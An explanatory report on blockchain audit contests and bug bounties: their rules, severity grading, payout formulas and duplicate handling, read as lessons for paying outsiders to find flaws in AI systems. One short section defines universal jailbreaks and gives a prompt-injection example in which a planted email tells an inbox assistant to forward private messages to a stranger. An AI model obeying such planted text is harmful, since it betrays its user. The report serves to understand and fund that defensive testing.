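# What public smart contract audit contests teach about markets for AI vulnerability discovery

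## How audit contests, bug bounties and private audits work

In an audit contest, anyone may search a fixed body of code for flaws during a set period, and the people who report valid ones share a prize pot. The format grew up around blockchains, alongside two older ways of paying people to find flaws. In a private audit, a project hires a team and pays for its time, whatever the team finds. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report in a live system. AI companies now pay outsiders for finding flaws too, and audit contests are of interest to them because most contests published their rules and findings.

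### Smart contracts, and why flaws in them cost money so fast

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, with no single owner. A smart contract is a program stored on that ledger that holds and moves money by fixed rules. When someone sends the program a transaction, the computers on the network run the program and update the balances. Decentralized finance, or DeFi, is the collection of lending markets, exchanges and similar services that developers have built from these programs, so a borrower deals with code instead of a loan officer.

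The network runs the code even if it contains a mistake. *PoCo* (Andersson, Hobbelhagen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example modelled on an April 2023 contest for a project called Caviar. The project offered flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays inside a single transaction. Its documentation set the fee at 0.0025 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, but the code charged 25 wei. A wei is a billionth of a billionth of an ether, so the borrower paid one part in a hundred trillion of the intended fee. That mistake costs a project its fees, but one of the same size in the function that handles withdrawals could cost it everything its users have deposited.

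Most projects publish their code, so an attacker can usually read it, and can send the contract a transaction at any hour. Ethereum adds a new block of transactions about every twelve seconds, so a successful attack may be over before the developers notice it, and no bank can reverse the theft. Andersson and colleagues note that developers cannot alter a contract once it is on the blockchain. Many projects can pause their contracts or redirect users to new ones, but that only prevents further thefts. In 2016 Ethereum's community changed the ledger to undo a theft from an investment fund called The DAO, but communities very rarely do this.

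Losses from security incidents are large, though estimates differ. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) lists 218 incidents between January 2022 and March 2026, with losses of about $7.76 billion, or some $36 million per incident. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites industry counts of 149 incidents costing $1.42 billion in 2024 and 135 costing $3.67 billion in 2025. Those two years alone have more incidents than Beyer's whole list, so the compilers must be using different thresholds. By either count, searching for vulnerabilities before launch costs much less than an average incident. The full contests that Code4rena, the first contest platform, advertised on its home page in early 2025 had prize pots of $20,000 to $150,000.

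### One contest from start to finish

Platforms differ in detail, but Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024) treats them as similar enough for lessons from Code4rena to apply elsewhere. The account below follows Code4rena's rules as of 2026, the year the company announced that it would close.

The sponsor, the project that pays, first sets the code version, the scope and the prize pot. The scope lists the files researchers should examine and the problems the sponsor already knows about, including those from earlier audits. A report that repeats a known problem generally earns nothing.

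Then the search opens, typically for one to three weeks. Many contests were shorter, and *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (2025) puts the usual length at three to seven days. Researchers register, read the code alone or in teams, and submit their reports through a private form. Each serious flaw needs its own report, while minor ones go together in one document. For code in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, most researchers also had to attach a proof of concept, a short program that triggers the flaw. In the Caviar example, this program takes out a flash loan and checks that the borrower paid only 25 wei. Code4rena capped the number of reports from people with no track record to limit spam. Anyone who discussed a finding in public before the final report came out risked losing the award and being banned from later contests.

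After the deadline, a judge reviews the reports. Code4rena's judges were independent researchers, vetted by the company and paid a fee. The sponsor could comment, but under Code4rena's *Judging criteria* the judge decided whether a report was valid, how severe the flaw was and which reports described the same flaw. A high-severity flaw allows assets to be stolen, lost or compromised. A medium-severity flaw disrupts the service, or leaks value only under certain stated conditions. Two reports are duplicates if they share a root cause, which in practice means that one reasonable repair would fix both. If one Caviar researcher had reported that borrowers underpay and another that the pool's owner loses income, the judge would have grouped the reports, because correcting the fee would fix both problems.

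Judging takes a lot of labour. The platform Sherlock received 366 submissions in a contest on software for Fusaka, an Ethereum upgrade. *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026) reports that these yielded only 15 valid issues, five of high severity, two of medium and eight of low.

Once the judge has made provisional decisions, the sponsor and the researchers get 48 hours to object. At Code4rena, researchers could object only if they had passed an identity check and submitted at least one finding. Objectors could clarify what they had written or point out that the judge had grouped two reports wrongly, but could not bring new evidence. After that, the judge's decision was final.

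The platform then divides the pot using a formula based on each finding's severity and number of duplicates. Code4rena paid in two batches to give winners time to complete their tax and identity paperwork. A public report describing the valid findings comes last. Code4rena usually released every submission with it, including the rejected ones. Some sponsors also paid for a mitigation review, a closed contest in which a few researchers check the repairs.

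Contests on code that is already live and holding money need more caution, so Code4rena hid all submissions in them from researchers after the deadline. It also skipped the objection period unless the sponsor confirmed that no report affected live code.

### How the three ways of buying a search differ

| | Audit contest | Bug bounty | Private audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sponsor pays for | Valid flaws, out of a pot fixed in advance | Each valid flaw, at a posted rate | The team's time |
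| Who bears the risk of finding nothing | Mostly researchers if the pot is refundable, otherwise the sponsor too | Researchers | The sponsor |
| When the search happens | Days or weeks, usually before launch | For as long as the offer stands, usually after launch | Days or weeks, usually before launch |
| Who may take part | Anyone who registers | Anyone who meets the programme's conditions | The hired team |

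Audit contests have shifted much of the financial risk from sponsors to auditors. Around 2022, sponsors commonly put up a pot that they would not get back, according to *Code4rena will run audit contests for free*, a post by Luna Tong of Zellic, the private audit firm that bought Code4rena. By the time of that post, sponsors normally got back 96 percent of the pot if nobody found a high or medium severity flaw. The other 4 percent went to the three best reports on minor issues, and the sponsor paid the judge separately. If a contest with a $100,000 pot turned up no high or medium severity flaws, the sponsor would pay $4,000 plus the judge's fee, and everyone who had spent two weeks reading the code would be competing for that $4,000.

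Researchers can make this calculation too. Tong concedes in *Choosing an Audit Competition* that refundable pots generally reduce turnout, and that Code4rena used to advise against them before they became the industry norm. Turnout should fall most for code that other auditors have already cleaned up, because researchers have the least reason to expect a payout there. If a contest on such code finds few bugs, the code may be sound, or few people may have looked hard.

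In a bug bounty, the researcher also risks someone else reporting the flaw first. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) describes programmes that reward only the first report of a flaw, so a researcher can spend weeks on one and earn nothing. It puts duplicates at 30 to 40 percent of submissions. Contests removed the race to report first. In a blog post from its first year, Code4rena promised to pay for any valid bug sent in during the contest, even if another person had reported it earlier, and advertised this as "no spec work". That was an overstatement, since a researcher who finds nothing valid in a contest also earns nothing. But a careful researcher who reports a bug after a faster one now shares the reward instead of losing it.

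Private auditors get their fee regardless of what they find, but their time is limited. Tong, in *Why We Acquired Code4rena*, explains that a team on a fixed schedule concentrates on catastrophic failures, such as the theft of all funds, and sometimes has to neglect less critical parts of the code. A crowd can cover those parts. Tong's firm recommends buying both services, but it also sells both, so it has a commercial interest in that advice. Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities, make the related point that a private audit depends on the perspectives of a few people.

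Advertised participant counts can be an unreliable guide to how many people a contest adds, because some platforms count everyone who clicks a button to join. Tong compares two or three private auditors with "hundreds" of contestants, but also complains that a rival claimed 573 participants for a contest with a $1.2 million pot when only 58 of them had submitted a valid finding.

Bounties are open to anyone in principle, but conditions vary. One programme on Immunefi, the best-known bounty platform for blockchains, excludes residents of countries under American or United Nations sanctions and requires government identification before it pays for a critical flaw. Code4rena, which ran bounties as well as contests, took a deposit of about $25 with each bounty report and kept it if the report was invalid. In most of its bounties, the sponsor judged the reports and so decided whether it owed any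 money, although researchers could appeal. Outside blockchains, bounties are by far the most common open format. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) notes that governments and technology companies use them, including companies with strong security teams. The Swiss federal administration has adopted them as a main security measure.

### The platforms

Immunefi launched in December 2020 as a bug bounty platform. By June 2024 its payouts had passed $100 million for more than 3,000 reports, according to The Block's *Web3 bug bounty platform Immunefi surpasses $100 million in ethical hacker payouts* (2024). That is an average of roughly $33,000 per report.

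Code4rena started the contest format in 2021. Early contests typically drew between five and twelve competitors, and the company made an announcement when more than 20 searched the code of Spartan Protocol for a share of $80,000. After four months, its two top earners were approaching $200,000 and $150,000. The contests then grew quickly. Code4rena (2024) reported that 1,323 researchers won a prize in 2023, 927 of them for the first time.

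Other companies copied the format. Sherlock began running contests in 2022. In 2023, the audit businesses Cyfrin and Spearbit followed with CodeHawks and Cantina, respectively. Immunefi added contests to its bounties. In August 2024, *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions* (Len, 2024) described numerous platforms competing to connect projects with researchers. Zellic bought Code4rena that month (The Block, *Zellic acquires Paradigm-backed smart contract audit platform Code4rena*, 2024).

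Code4rena's totals depend on the date. In early 2025 its home page listed 455 completed audits, 10,409 registered researchers and 1,365 distinct high-severity flaws. Another copy of the page lists 458 audits but the same numbers of researchers and flaws, so the company evidently did not update its counters together. The number of flaws is still believable, because *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* extracted 1,361 from the published reports of 352 contests up to October 2024. *Code4rena*, an entry in the software company QuickNode's directory of blockchain tools, gives a later, second-hand count of more than 500 audits, 16,600 registered researchers and 1,600 high-severity flaws. These are the best available figures for the platform's final size, but registering takes only a few minutes, and most of those 16,600 people probably never won anything.

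### Flaws in AI systems, and AI that finds flaws

Companies also pay outsiders to find weaknesses in AI systems, such as universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of questions its developer has forbidden. Someone who has one could ask about each step of making a weapon without needing a new trick for every question.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an AI agent reads, and the text makes the agent act against its user. For example, an email might contain an instruction for the user's inbox-sorting assistant to forward private messages to a stranger.

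In both cases the AI is the thing under test. AI is also used to test other software, which raises separate questions about who should be paid for a machine's discovery and who reads all the reports. *PoCo* is one such tool. A researcher finds a flaw in a smart contract and describes it in ordinary language, and the AI agent writes the proof of concept. Andersson and colleagues tested it on 23 real flaws with three models from 2025 and obtained 32 correct exploits in total, about three times as many as from a more scripted use of the same kind of model.

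Other tools search for vulnerabilities themselves. Code4rena ran one, Zellic's V12, on every contest's code and shared its findings with all contestants, usually within the first two days. Those findings counted as known issues, so researchers could earn money only from issues V12 had missed.

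## How severity grades and prize pots set the reward for a flaw

At Code4rena, a high-severity flaw earns 10 points and a medium one earns 3. After the contest, the platform divides the pot by the total number of points, so nobody knows what a flaw is worth in dollars until the judge has finished grading. A researcher's reward depends on whether the judge grades the flaw high or medium and on what everyone else has found.

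### Where high ends and medium begins

A high-severity flaw at Code4rena endangers assets, which include private data and access rights as well as money. Under Code4rena's *Severity classifications*, the danger can be indirect if the attack path has no "hand-wavy hypotheticals". A medium-severity flaw can disrupt the service or leak value through "a hypothetical attack path with stated assumptions, but external requirements". Anything less serious goes into a quality assurance (QA) report. High and medium grades both allow indirect attacks that depend on conditions, so the judge has to decide whether a condition is a reasonable assumption or a hand-wavy one.

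Sherlock's *Criteria for Issue Validity* sets numerical thresholds for the same distinction. A high-severity flaw causes a direct loss without requiring extensive external conditions, and the loss must exceed both $10 and 1 percent of a user's principal or yield, or of the project's fees. For a medium-severity flaw, the percentage drops to 0.01, and the loss may depend on certain external conditions or be tightly constrained. A flaw that breaks a core function can also be medium. Sherlock treats a 0.01 percent loss that an attacker can repeat indefinitely as a total loss, and it does not consider the likelihood of an attack when grading severity.

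The flash loan flaw from the Caviar contest could get different grades under the two standards. The project lost practically its entire fee on every loan, so under Sherlock's thresholds the flaw could be high severity once the missing fees passed $10. Under Code4rena's rule for lost fees, rounding errors are low severity and the grade for real amounts depends on "specific conditions and likelihood considerations", so a judge there could reasonably have chosen medium.

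Even with numerical thresholds, Sherlock's judges must distinguish "extensive" external conditions from "certain" ones. The company keeps adjusting the rules, and its *Criteria Changelog* had reached version 1.12 by June 2025.

Platforms that do consider likelihood have trouble grading flaws that would be disastrous but are only moderately likely to be exploited. Cyfrin's *Findings Severity* rates such a flaw medium. Cyfrin also runs CodeHawks, but CodeHawks' *How to evaluate a finding severity* marks the same case "H/M", which leaves the judge to choose between high and medium. Both guides list subjectivity as a factor in grading.

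The same severity grade can also mean different things in different contests. The Fusaka contest covered the software that runs Ethereum itself, and its organisers graded flaws by the share of the network they could affect. According to *SPECA* (2026), a high-severity flaw could affect more than 33 percent of the network and a medium more than 5 percent, so a flaw that could disrupt 30 percent of Ethereum was graded medium.

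### From points to dollars

The platform calculates an award by multiplying the pool for serious flaws by the researcher's share of all the points. In Code4rena's *Awarding*, a high-severity flaw starts at 10 points and a medium-severity flaw at 3. The report that the judge selects for publication gets 30 percent more, so a sole finder gets 13 points for a high and 3.9 for a medium. Flaws with several finders carry fewer points in total. Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* also starts from 10 and 3 points.

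Code4rena's *Historical info* gives the figures for a contest on a project called Numoen. Of the $50,000 pot, Code4rena reserved $5,000 for QA reports and $2,500 for suggestions that would make the code cheaper to run, which left $42,500 for serious flaws. Researchers found one high-severity flaw and six medium-severity flaws.

| Flaw | Researchers who reported it | Points | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
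| High 1 | 1 | 13.00 | $17,616 |
| Medium 1 | 5 | 2.09 | $2,827 |
| Medium 2 | 1 | 3.90 | $5,285 |
| Medium 3 | 1 | 3.90 | $5,285 |
| Medium 4 | 2 | 3.11 | $4,207 |
| Medium 5 | 3 | 2.27 | $3,073 |
| Medium 6 | 2 | 3.11 | $4,207 |

The points add up to 31.36, so each point was worth about $1,355. A researcher called hansfriese was the only one to report the high-severity flaw and one of the medium-severity flaws, and shared credit for another medium. These findings earned hansfriese $25,278, or 59 percent of the pool for serious flaws.

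If the judge had graded Medium 3, which another researcher reported alone, as high, it would have earned 13 points instead of 3.9. The total would have risen to 40.46 points, making each point worth $1,050. The finder would have received $13,654 instead of $5,285, and hansfriese would have lost about $5,700. The sponsor would still have paid $42,500, because grades change how researchers divide a guaranteed pot but not its size.

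The weights also influence where researchers look. Len, who writes for an audit firm that competes with contests for business, says a common low-severity flaw can pay each finder less than $1. Len concludes that researchers will look for the kinds of high-severity flaw they specialise in and then move on to the next project, leaving other parts of the code barely read. That seems to describe the incentive correctly, but it doesn't show how much code researchers actually skip.

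Another platform limits how far flaws of different grades compete for the same money. Under HackenProof's *[CA] Bounty Distribution Rules*, 40 percent of the pot goes to critical flaws, 30 percent to high and 15 percent to medium. The reward for a critical flaw can therefore shrink if contestants find other critical flaws, but not if they find many medium ones.

### The same flaw in clean code and in buggy code

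In a single shared pot, the reward for each flaw falls as researchers find more, even though the danger it poses to users' money may be the same. In a $100,000 pot where a high is worth 10 points, a medium is worth 3, and each flaw has one finder, a high earns the whole $100,000 if it is the only serious flaw found. If researchers also find five mediums, the high earns $40,000, because it has 10 of the 25 points. If they find five highs and ten mediums in total, each high earns $12,500.

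A medium that is the only finding in a contest also earns $100,000, as a high would, because grades only affect how researchers divide the money among themselves.

A contest on the lending service ZeroLend suggests that each flaw earns less when code has many severe ones. The pot was $200,000, four times Numoen's. Immunefi's *Audit Comp* (2024) lists nine valid flaws for the winner, eight of them critical or high, and a prize of $49,378. That is about $5,500 per flaw, less than a third of what the single high-severity flaw in Numoen earned. The comparison is only approximate because Immunefi's scoring differs from Code4rena's and other contestants may also have found some of the nine flaws.

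In a bounty program, unlike a contest, one flaw does not reduce the reward for another. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2024 the company raised the maximum for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. If outsiders find ten such flaws, Google may owe ten large rewards, whereas a contest sponsor pays the same total for ten severe flaws as for two.

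This makes contests good value for sponsors with bad code. A guaranteed pot also helps sponsors with good code, because researchers as a group receive the full amount however little there is to find, so they have a reason to keep looking. In many Code4rena contests before 2025, the platform divided the money for serious flaws among the QA reports if nobody found a high or medium. In one example from its documentation, 18 such reports shared about $52,500, and the best of them earned $18,342, more than hansfriese received for the Numoen high. Sponsors understandably began asking for their money back.

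### The case for and against refundable pots

Besides the standard 96 percent refund, Code4rena offered a tiered version that returned part of the pot if researchers found medium-severity flaws but no high-severity ones. Tong's main argument for refunds is that a sponsor pays very little when a contest turns up nothing that needs fixing. Refunds make sense because a sponsor cannot see how hard an open crowd has worked, and must pay out a guaranteed pot in full even if everyone has only skimmed the code. With a refundable pot, the payment depends on the findings, which the sponsor can check.

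However, it also gives the sponsor a reason to dispute findings. If researchers have submitted a single borderline medium in a contest with a $100,000 pot, the sponsor saves $96,000 by persuading the judge to downgrade it. Once there are two solid mediums, downgrading a third saves nothing. The temptation is therefore greatest when the code is cleanest, because the entire payment may depend on one disputed report. A tiered refund creates the same temptation to dispute the first high.

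The main protection against a sponsor getting a valid finding downgraded is that the judge decides and the sponsor can only comment. Platforms seem to recognise the problem. Sherlock's conduct rules for bounties, for example, forbid sponsors to call a report known or duplicate without clear evidence of where the flaw was already public. The rule suggests that some sponsors have tried this, or at least that Sherlock expected them to, but we can't tell from it how often sponsors get valid contest findings downgraded.

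Refundable pots reduce turnout most for well-checked code, because researchers are less likely to expect a serious flaw there. Suppose researchers think there is a 20 percent chance that any of them will find one. A guaranteed $100,000 pot is worth $100,000 to the group, while a refundable one is worth the guaranteed $4,000 plus 20 percent of the remaining $96,000, or $23,200. If they put the chance at 90 percent, the refundable pot is worth $90,400, and the refund clause hardly matters.

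A sponsor with clean code could make up the difference by offering more. At a 20 percent chance, a refundable pot of about $430,000 would have the same expected payout as a guaranteed $100,000. But a small project might be unable to pay that much if someone found a flaw, and researchers would still risk working for next to nothing. A partial guarantee is probably more practical, and the sponsor of the best-known large contest chose one.

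### The zkSync contest

zkSync Era is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and then settles them there. Its Code4rena contest had a pot of $1.1 million, and Code4rena called it the biggest it had ever run. People often date it to 2024, when news of the results spread, but the search ran from October 2 to 23, 2023. zkSync committed $330,000, or 30 percent of the pot, regardless of what researchers found. Its developer, Matter Labs, had already spent about $5 million on private audits.

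A researcher known as xuwinnie won $502,042, according to Sherlock's contest record for the researcher. That is about 46 percent of the pot. Code4rena's *XuWinnie*, an interview with the winner, credits xuwinnie with five high-severity flaws, four of which nobody else reported. Xuwinnie had not known Rust, one of the programming languages involved, before zkSync announced the contest, and read the Rust documentation to prepare. So the prize drew a capable researcher into unfamiliar work. It may also have hurt other sponsors, because xuwinnie expected to be less interested in contests with small pots afterward.

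### Rewards tied to the money at risk

Even a record prize pot has no fixed relation to the losses a flaw could cause. The security team ChainLight reported a flaw in zkSync Era that fell outside the scope of both the contest and the existing bounties, and Matter Labs paid it $50,000. Blockworks' *ChainLight saved zkSync Era from $1.9B exploit* puts the sum at stake at $1.9 billion, which means ChainLight received about $1 for every $38,000 it protected. Such estimates usually count everything a thief could take if nobody reacted in time, so the real ratio may be less extreme.

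Some blockchain bounties pay a percentage of the funds a flaw puts at risk, up to a cap, so that the reward for reporting the flaw is not too far below what an attacker could gain by exploiting it. A cap is hard to avoid because most of the money in a DeFi project belongs to its users, and the project could not pay out a large fraction of it.

For large projects, the cap matters much more than the percentage. A guide for bug hunters on skills.sh, which is not an official source, lists rewards of $100,000 to $1.1 million for critical flaws in ZKsync Era on Immunefi, and gives the value held in the system as $322 million. If the programme paid 10 percent of the funds at risk, the reward would stop growing once a flaw exposed $11 million, and a flaw exposing the full $322 million would earn about a third of one percent of that sum. Someone who expected to keep even 1 percent of the money would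 make more by stealing it. Most people who report flaws are presumably not considering theft, but a capped bounty on a large project gives the few who are little financial reason to report the flaw instead.

### How much supply responds to price

The best data on how the number of reports responds to rewards come from bounties rather than contests. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used records from HackerOne, the largest bounty platform, from August 2014 to January 2020, with more than 3,800 observations that each covered one programme in one month. They related the number of valid reports to the average bounty, adjusting for the programme's age, the speed of repairs, and the company's industry, revenue and fame.

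Sridhar and Ng found that in a typical programme, a 10 percent increase in bounties goes with 1 to 2 percent more valid reports, an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. The median programme received four valid reports a month, so by their estimates doubling its bounties would bring in roughly one more report every two months. They conclude that researchers mostly work for reasons other than money, such as experience and reputation, and that companies without much money can still benefit from a bounty.

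The study's results call for caution, partly because it had no data on severity and so counted a trivial flaw as much as a disastrous one. Sridhar and Ng think they probably underestimated the elasticity as a result. They also couldn't measure how much code each programme opened to researchers. To separate cause from coincidence, they used a statistical technique called instrumental variables for the speed of repairs and the number of new programmes, but not for the bounty itself. If companies raise bounties when reports decline, higher pay will look less effective than it is. Ng also worked at HackerOne, which benefits from the conclusion that modest bounties are good value.

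Wang and colleagues at Google compared the 18 months before the company raised its rewards in July 2024 with the six months from July onward, using data on 957 distinct flaws from 487 researchers. The number of flaws per month rose by 37 percent, while the average payment rose by 177 percent. That gives an elasticity of 0.21, very close to the HackerOne result. For flaws of high or critical severity, it was only slightly higher, at 0.24.

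The response was much stronger for the best reports and the most sensitive systems. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, an elasticity of 1.34. For flaws in the most sensitive systems, where Google had roughly tripled the maximum reward, Wang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 7.24. That estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 2.2 to 32.4) because such flaws were so rare before the increase. The paper's percentages imply about one every three months before the increase and more than three a month after it.

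Experienced researchers moved toward the most valuable targets and a small group of unusually productive people joined, but Google did not attract more newcomers than before. The share of flaws from less sensitive systems in the second-lowest tier fell by about half, so some of the gain may have come from effort diverted from those systems.

These estimates come from a single price change. The elasticities are calculated from what Google actually paid, which depends on the quality of the flaws as well as the posted rewards. The average payment also rose by 76 percent in two Google programmes that had not changed their rewards. But the number of flaws in those programmes did not increase significantly, and the rise in the most sensitive category at Google's main programme was so abrupt that the price change is the most likely explanation.

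The two studies suggest that raising all rewards is an expensive way to get more reports, while concentrating money on the most dangerous flaws can work well. Contestants may respond less to higher rewards than bounty hunters do. A bounty hunter can look up the price of a flaw in advance, but a contestant has to guess how many others will enter and what they will find. Doubling a pot may therefore not double what a researcher expects to earn.

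### Inflated counts of severe flaws

Sponsors choosing a platform want to know how many severe flaws their money will buy, and some platforms exploit this. Tong describes a rival's sales presentation that claimed 248 high-severity findings in a contest with a $60,000 pot. A pot of that size usually covers about 3,000 lines of code, so this would mean a high-severity flaw every 12 lines. If all 248 had been separate flaws, they would have earned an average of $242 each. Tong believes the rival counted every duplicate as a new finding, which would let a platform advertise one flaw reported by 20 people as 20 high-severity findings. Tong was also selling contests, but the arithmetic is convincing on its own.

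Published research shows a similar gap for the Fusaka contest, where *Beyond Code Reasoning* counts 15 valid issues among the 366 submissions and *SPECA* counts 101. The larger count probably includes many issues graded informational, which were improvements that developers accepted but that had no direct effect on security. It may also include duplicates.

Differences in grading make comparisons harder still. Tong has seen firms boast that a competitor's audits found no critical flaws when the competitor's scale had no "critical" grade. A platform can also raise its count of high-severity flaws by grading generously. As the Numoen example showed, when the pot is guaranteed, upgrading a flaw from medium to high costs the sponsor nothing, and it makes the contest look more productive. To compare platforms, a buyer has to read the published reports, count the distinct flaws and check what each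 platform means by "high".

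## How duplicate reports are paid and how the rules can be gamed

A judge has to decide which reports describe the same flaw before anyone can count the distinct flaws in a contest. The decision also affects how much people are paid. If two people each report a high-severity flaw at Code4rena and the judge rules that they found the same one, each gets 4.25 points instead of 10.

### When two reports describe the same flaw

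Two reports usually count as duplicates if they share a root cause, meaning that one reasonable repair would fix both. CodeHawks' *Payouts* gives the example of a contract that fails to check for the zero address, a blockchain account that nobody controls. One researcher reports that users can lose their funds and rates the flaw high severity. Another reports only that the contract gets some amounts slightly wrong and rates it low. These reports are duplicates because adding the check would fix both. If a third researcher reports that the contract also gets amounts wrong because it divides before it multiplies, that is a separate flaw, even though its effect is the same as in the second report.

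When one flaw has two effects, platforms differ in how they treat a report that shows only the lesser one. Code4rena grades the flaw by its worst effect, and a researcher who showed a lesser effect may receive only part of a share. Sherlock pays all duplicates at the highest grade, but a report qualifies only if it identifies the root cause, a valid attack path and an effect of at least medium severity. If one researcher found that a flaw causes a loss of funds and another noticed only that it makes amounts slightly wrong, the second would probably earn nothing at Sherlock. If the second researcher had shown a medium-severity effect, both would earn the same amount.

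Platforms disagree more about how to pay for a mistake that developers have repeated in several places. *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates*, by the large bounty platform Bugcrowd, advises companies to pay one reward for each change they have to make to their code. If attackers can slip commands into ten different database queries, repairing one leaves nine open, so the company should pay ten rewards. A firewall rule that blocks all ten attacks doesn't count as a single repair, because the code behind it is still vulnerable. But if all 50 pages of a website lack the same protection and one change would add it everywhere, Bugcrowd counts one flaw. If only five of the 50 lack it, Bugcrowd counts five.

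Sherlock groups repeated mistakes more readily. If the same logic error appears in several places, even in different contracts, the judge may treat it as one root cause, unless the code, the effects or the fixes differ. Sherlock's changelog lists a change to the duplication rules in June 2024 and a clarification in July, so it was evidently hard to define which reports count as duplicates.

The difference makes some sense, because in a contest the money for ten rewards comes out of the other contestants' shares. Ten separate highs with one finder each would be worth at least 100 points, while all the findings in the Numoen contest totaled about 31, so one researcher who searched the code for a single pattern could take most of the prize money. The drawback of grouping is that researchers earn little by listing all ten places, so the developers may fix only the ones that are reported.

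The third hard case is a vague report that duplicates a complete one. For full credit, Code4rena required researchers to demonstrate both the root cause and the worst effect it could have. Otherwise the judge could award 25, 50 or 75 percent of a share. Three people reported the flaw listed earlier as Medium 5 in Numoen. According to Code4rena's figures, one got half credit and $549, another got full credit and $1,098, and the third, whose report the judge selected for publication, got $1,427.

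Vague reports also reduce what complete ones earn, because the platform counts each vague report as a full one when it calculates how much to shrink the reward. Code4rena gives an example with $5,000 to divide between two high-severity flaws. One researcher reported the first flaw and earned $4,799. Nineteen reported the second, and 15 of them received only partial credit. Of the four complete reports, the selected one earned $22 and the other three earned $17 each, while the vaguest reports earned $4 each. Under the same formula, the other three complete reports would have earned about $392 each without the 15 partial-credit reports.

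### Paying only the first report

Most bounties avoid these calculations by paying only the earliest valid report. Google's page for researchers, *Duplicates*, mentions a case in which someone lost to a report filed seconds earlier. A researcher who expects rivals should therefore submit a report as soon as it is good enough to count, because someone who spends another day improving the explanation may be paid nothing.

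Researchers disagree about how to pay for duplicate reports. Intigriti, a bounty platform that pays only the first person to report a flaw, describes a poll in *Twitter Recap #2* in which about half of its community preferred that system. The rest wanted to split the reward or, less often, to give all of it to the best report. Supporters of splitting argued that everyone who found the flaw had done the work. Opponents replied that people would open several accounts and report the same flaw from each.

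Paying only the first report solves that problem, because the second account earns nothing. If five people find a flaw, one gets the full reward and the other four get nothing. But if they are equally likely to be first, each has a one in five chance of the full reward, which on average is more than they would get under the contest formulas below, because those shrink the reward before dividing it.

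Duplicates are also far more common in contests than in some live products. *Independent Discovery*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, cites a study of the Chrome browser in which only 15 of 668 flaws had multiple independent finders. Other studies it cites put the rate for browsers and Android phones at 11 to 22 percent a year. In the Numoen contest, four of the seven serious flaws had more than one finder. When dozens of people read the same files in the same two weeks, a first-to-report rule would leave a lot of good work unpaid.

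Some contests extend this protection to flaws the sponsor had already found. In a $40,000 contest for Spectra Finance, Immunefi promised to pay for duplicates and for issues the sponsor knew about privately, so the sponsor couldn't avoid paying by claiming to have known already. Code4rena, however, had an exception for certain critical flaws in live code. To encourage prompt reporting, it paid only the reports that met the exception's conditions and excluded other duplicates.

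### Sharing with decay

Most contest platforms let everyone who found a flaw share the reward, but shrink the total as the number of finders grows. If n people report a flaw, each gets

S × r^(n−1) / n points.

S is the severity score, 10 for a high-severity flaw and 3 for a medium-severity one. The decay rate r is 0.85 at Code4rena and 0.9 at Cantina. Dividing by n splits the reward equally among the n finders. For each finder after the first, the factor r^(n−1) removes 15 percent of what is left at Code4rena and 10 percent at Cantina. The results for a high-severity flaw are as follows.

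| Finders | Code4rena, each | Code4rena, total | Cantina, each | Cantina, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 8.50 | 4.50 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 7.23 | 2.70 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 5.22 | 1.31 | 6.56 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 2.32 | 0.39 | 3.87 |

Cantina researchers can take the time to write a good report because a finding earns the same whenever they submit it during the contest. But they have little reason to do so if a mediocre report earns just as much. Code4rena gives researchers a reason by adding a 30 percent bonus for the report selected for publication. In its example, three people submit complete reports of the same high-severity finding. The author of the selected report gets 3.13 points, worth $1,040, and the others get 2.41 points each, worth $800. The bonus adds points to the contest's total, so it slightly reduces the value of everyone's points,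 not just those of the other two finders.

### Severe flaws that many people find

At r = 0.85, nine people who find the same high-severity flaw share 2.72 points, while the only finder of a medium-severity flaw gets 3. Each of the nine therefore earns about a tenth as much as the person who found the less dangerous flaw. If we include the bonus for selected reports, the high-severity flaw is worth less in total than the medium once eight people find it.

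This can be defended because the sponsor is paying for flaws it would otherwise have missed. The high would still have been reported if any one of its nine finders had not taken part, but the medium would have gone into the live product without its sole finder. Each extra report also takes up the judge's time. And the formula is unlikely to leave a severe flaw unreported just because researchers expect many others to report it, since a sole reporter would get the full reward.

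The sponsor still learns something from duplicate reports. CERT/CC notes that independent rediscovery suggests a flaw is easy to find, which makes it more likely that attackers know about it too. Duplicates may also describe different ways to exploit the same flaw, and their number can help estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. The formula pays very little for this information, and it pays least for the flaws that attackers would be most likely to find.

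It seems right to pay less for each duplicate, but the point at which a high becomes worth less than a medium is fairly arbitrary. At Cantina, this happens when 13 people find the same high. CodeHawks also uses r = 0.9 but gives a high five times as many points as a medium, so it happens at 17. A platform that wants auditors to keep looking for severe flaws can give highs more points relative to mediums without changing how it treats duplicates.

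### Filing the same flaw twice

The decay is also meant to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as several researchers. If finders split a fixed reward equally, a researcher who found the same bug as one other person could report it again from a second account and take two thirds of the reward instead of half. With decay, the extra report also shrinks the total reward being split.

To see whether that is enough, suppose m honest rivals have found the same flaw. A researcher who files it once brings the number of reports to m + 1 and gets S × r^m / (m + 1) points. Filing it twice brings the number to m + 2 and gives the researcher two shares, or 2 × S × r^(m+1) / (m + 2) points. The second amount is larger when

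r > (m + 2) / (2(m + 1)).

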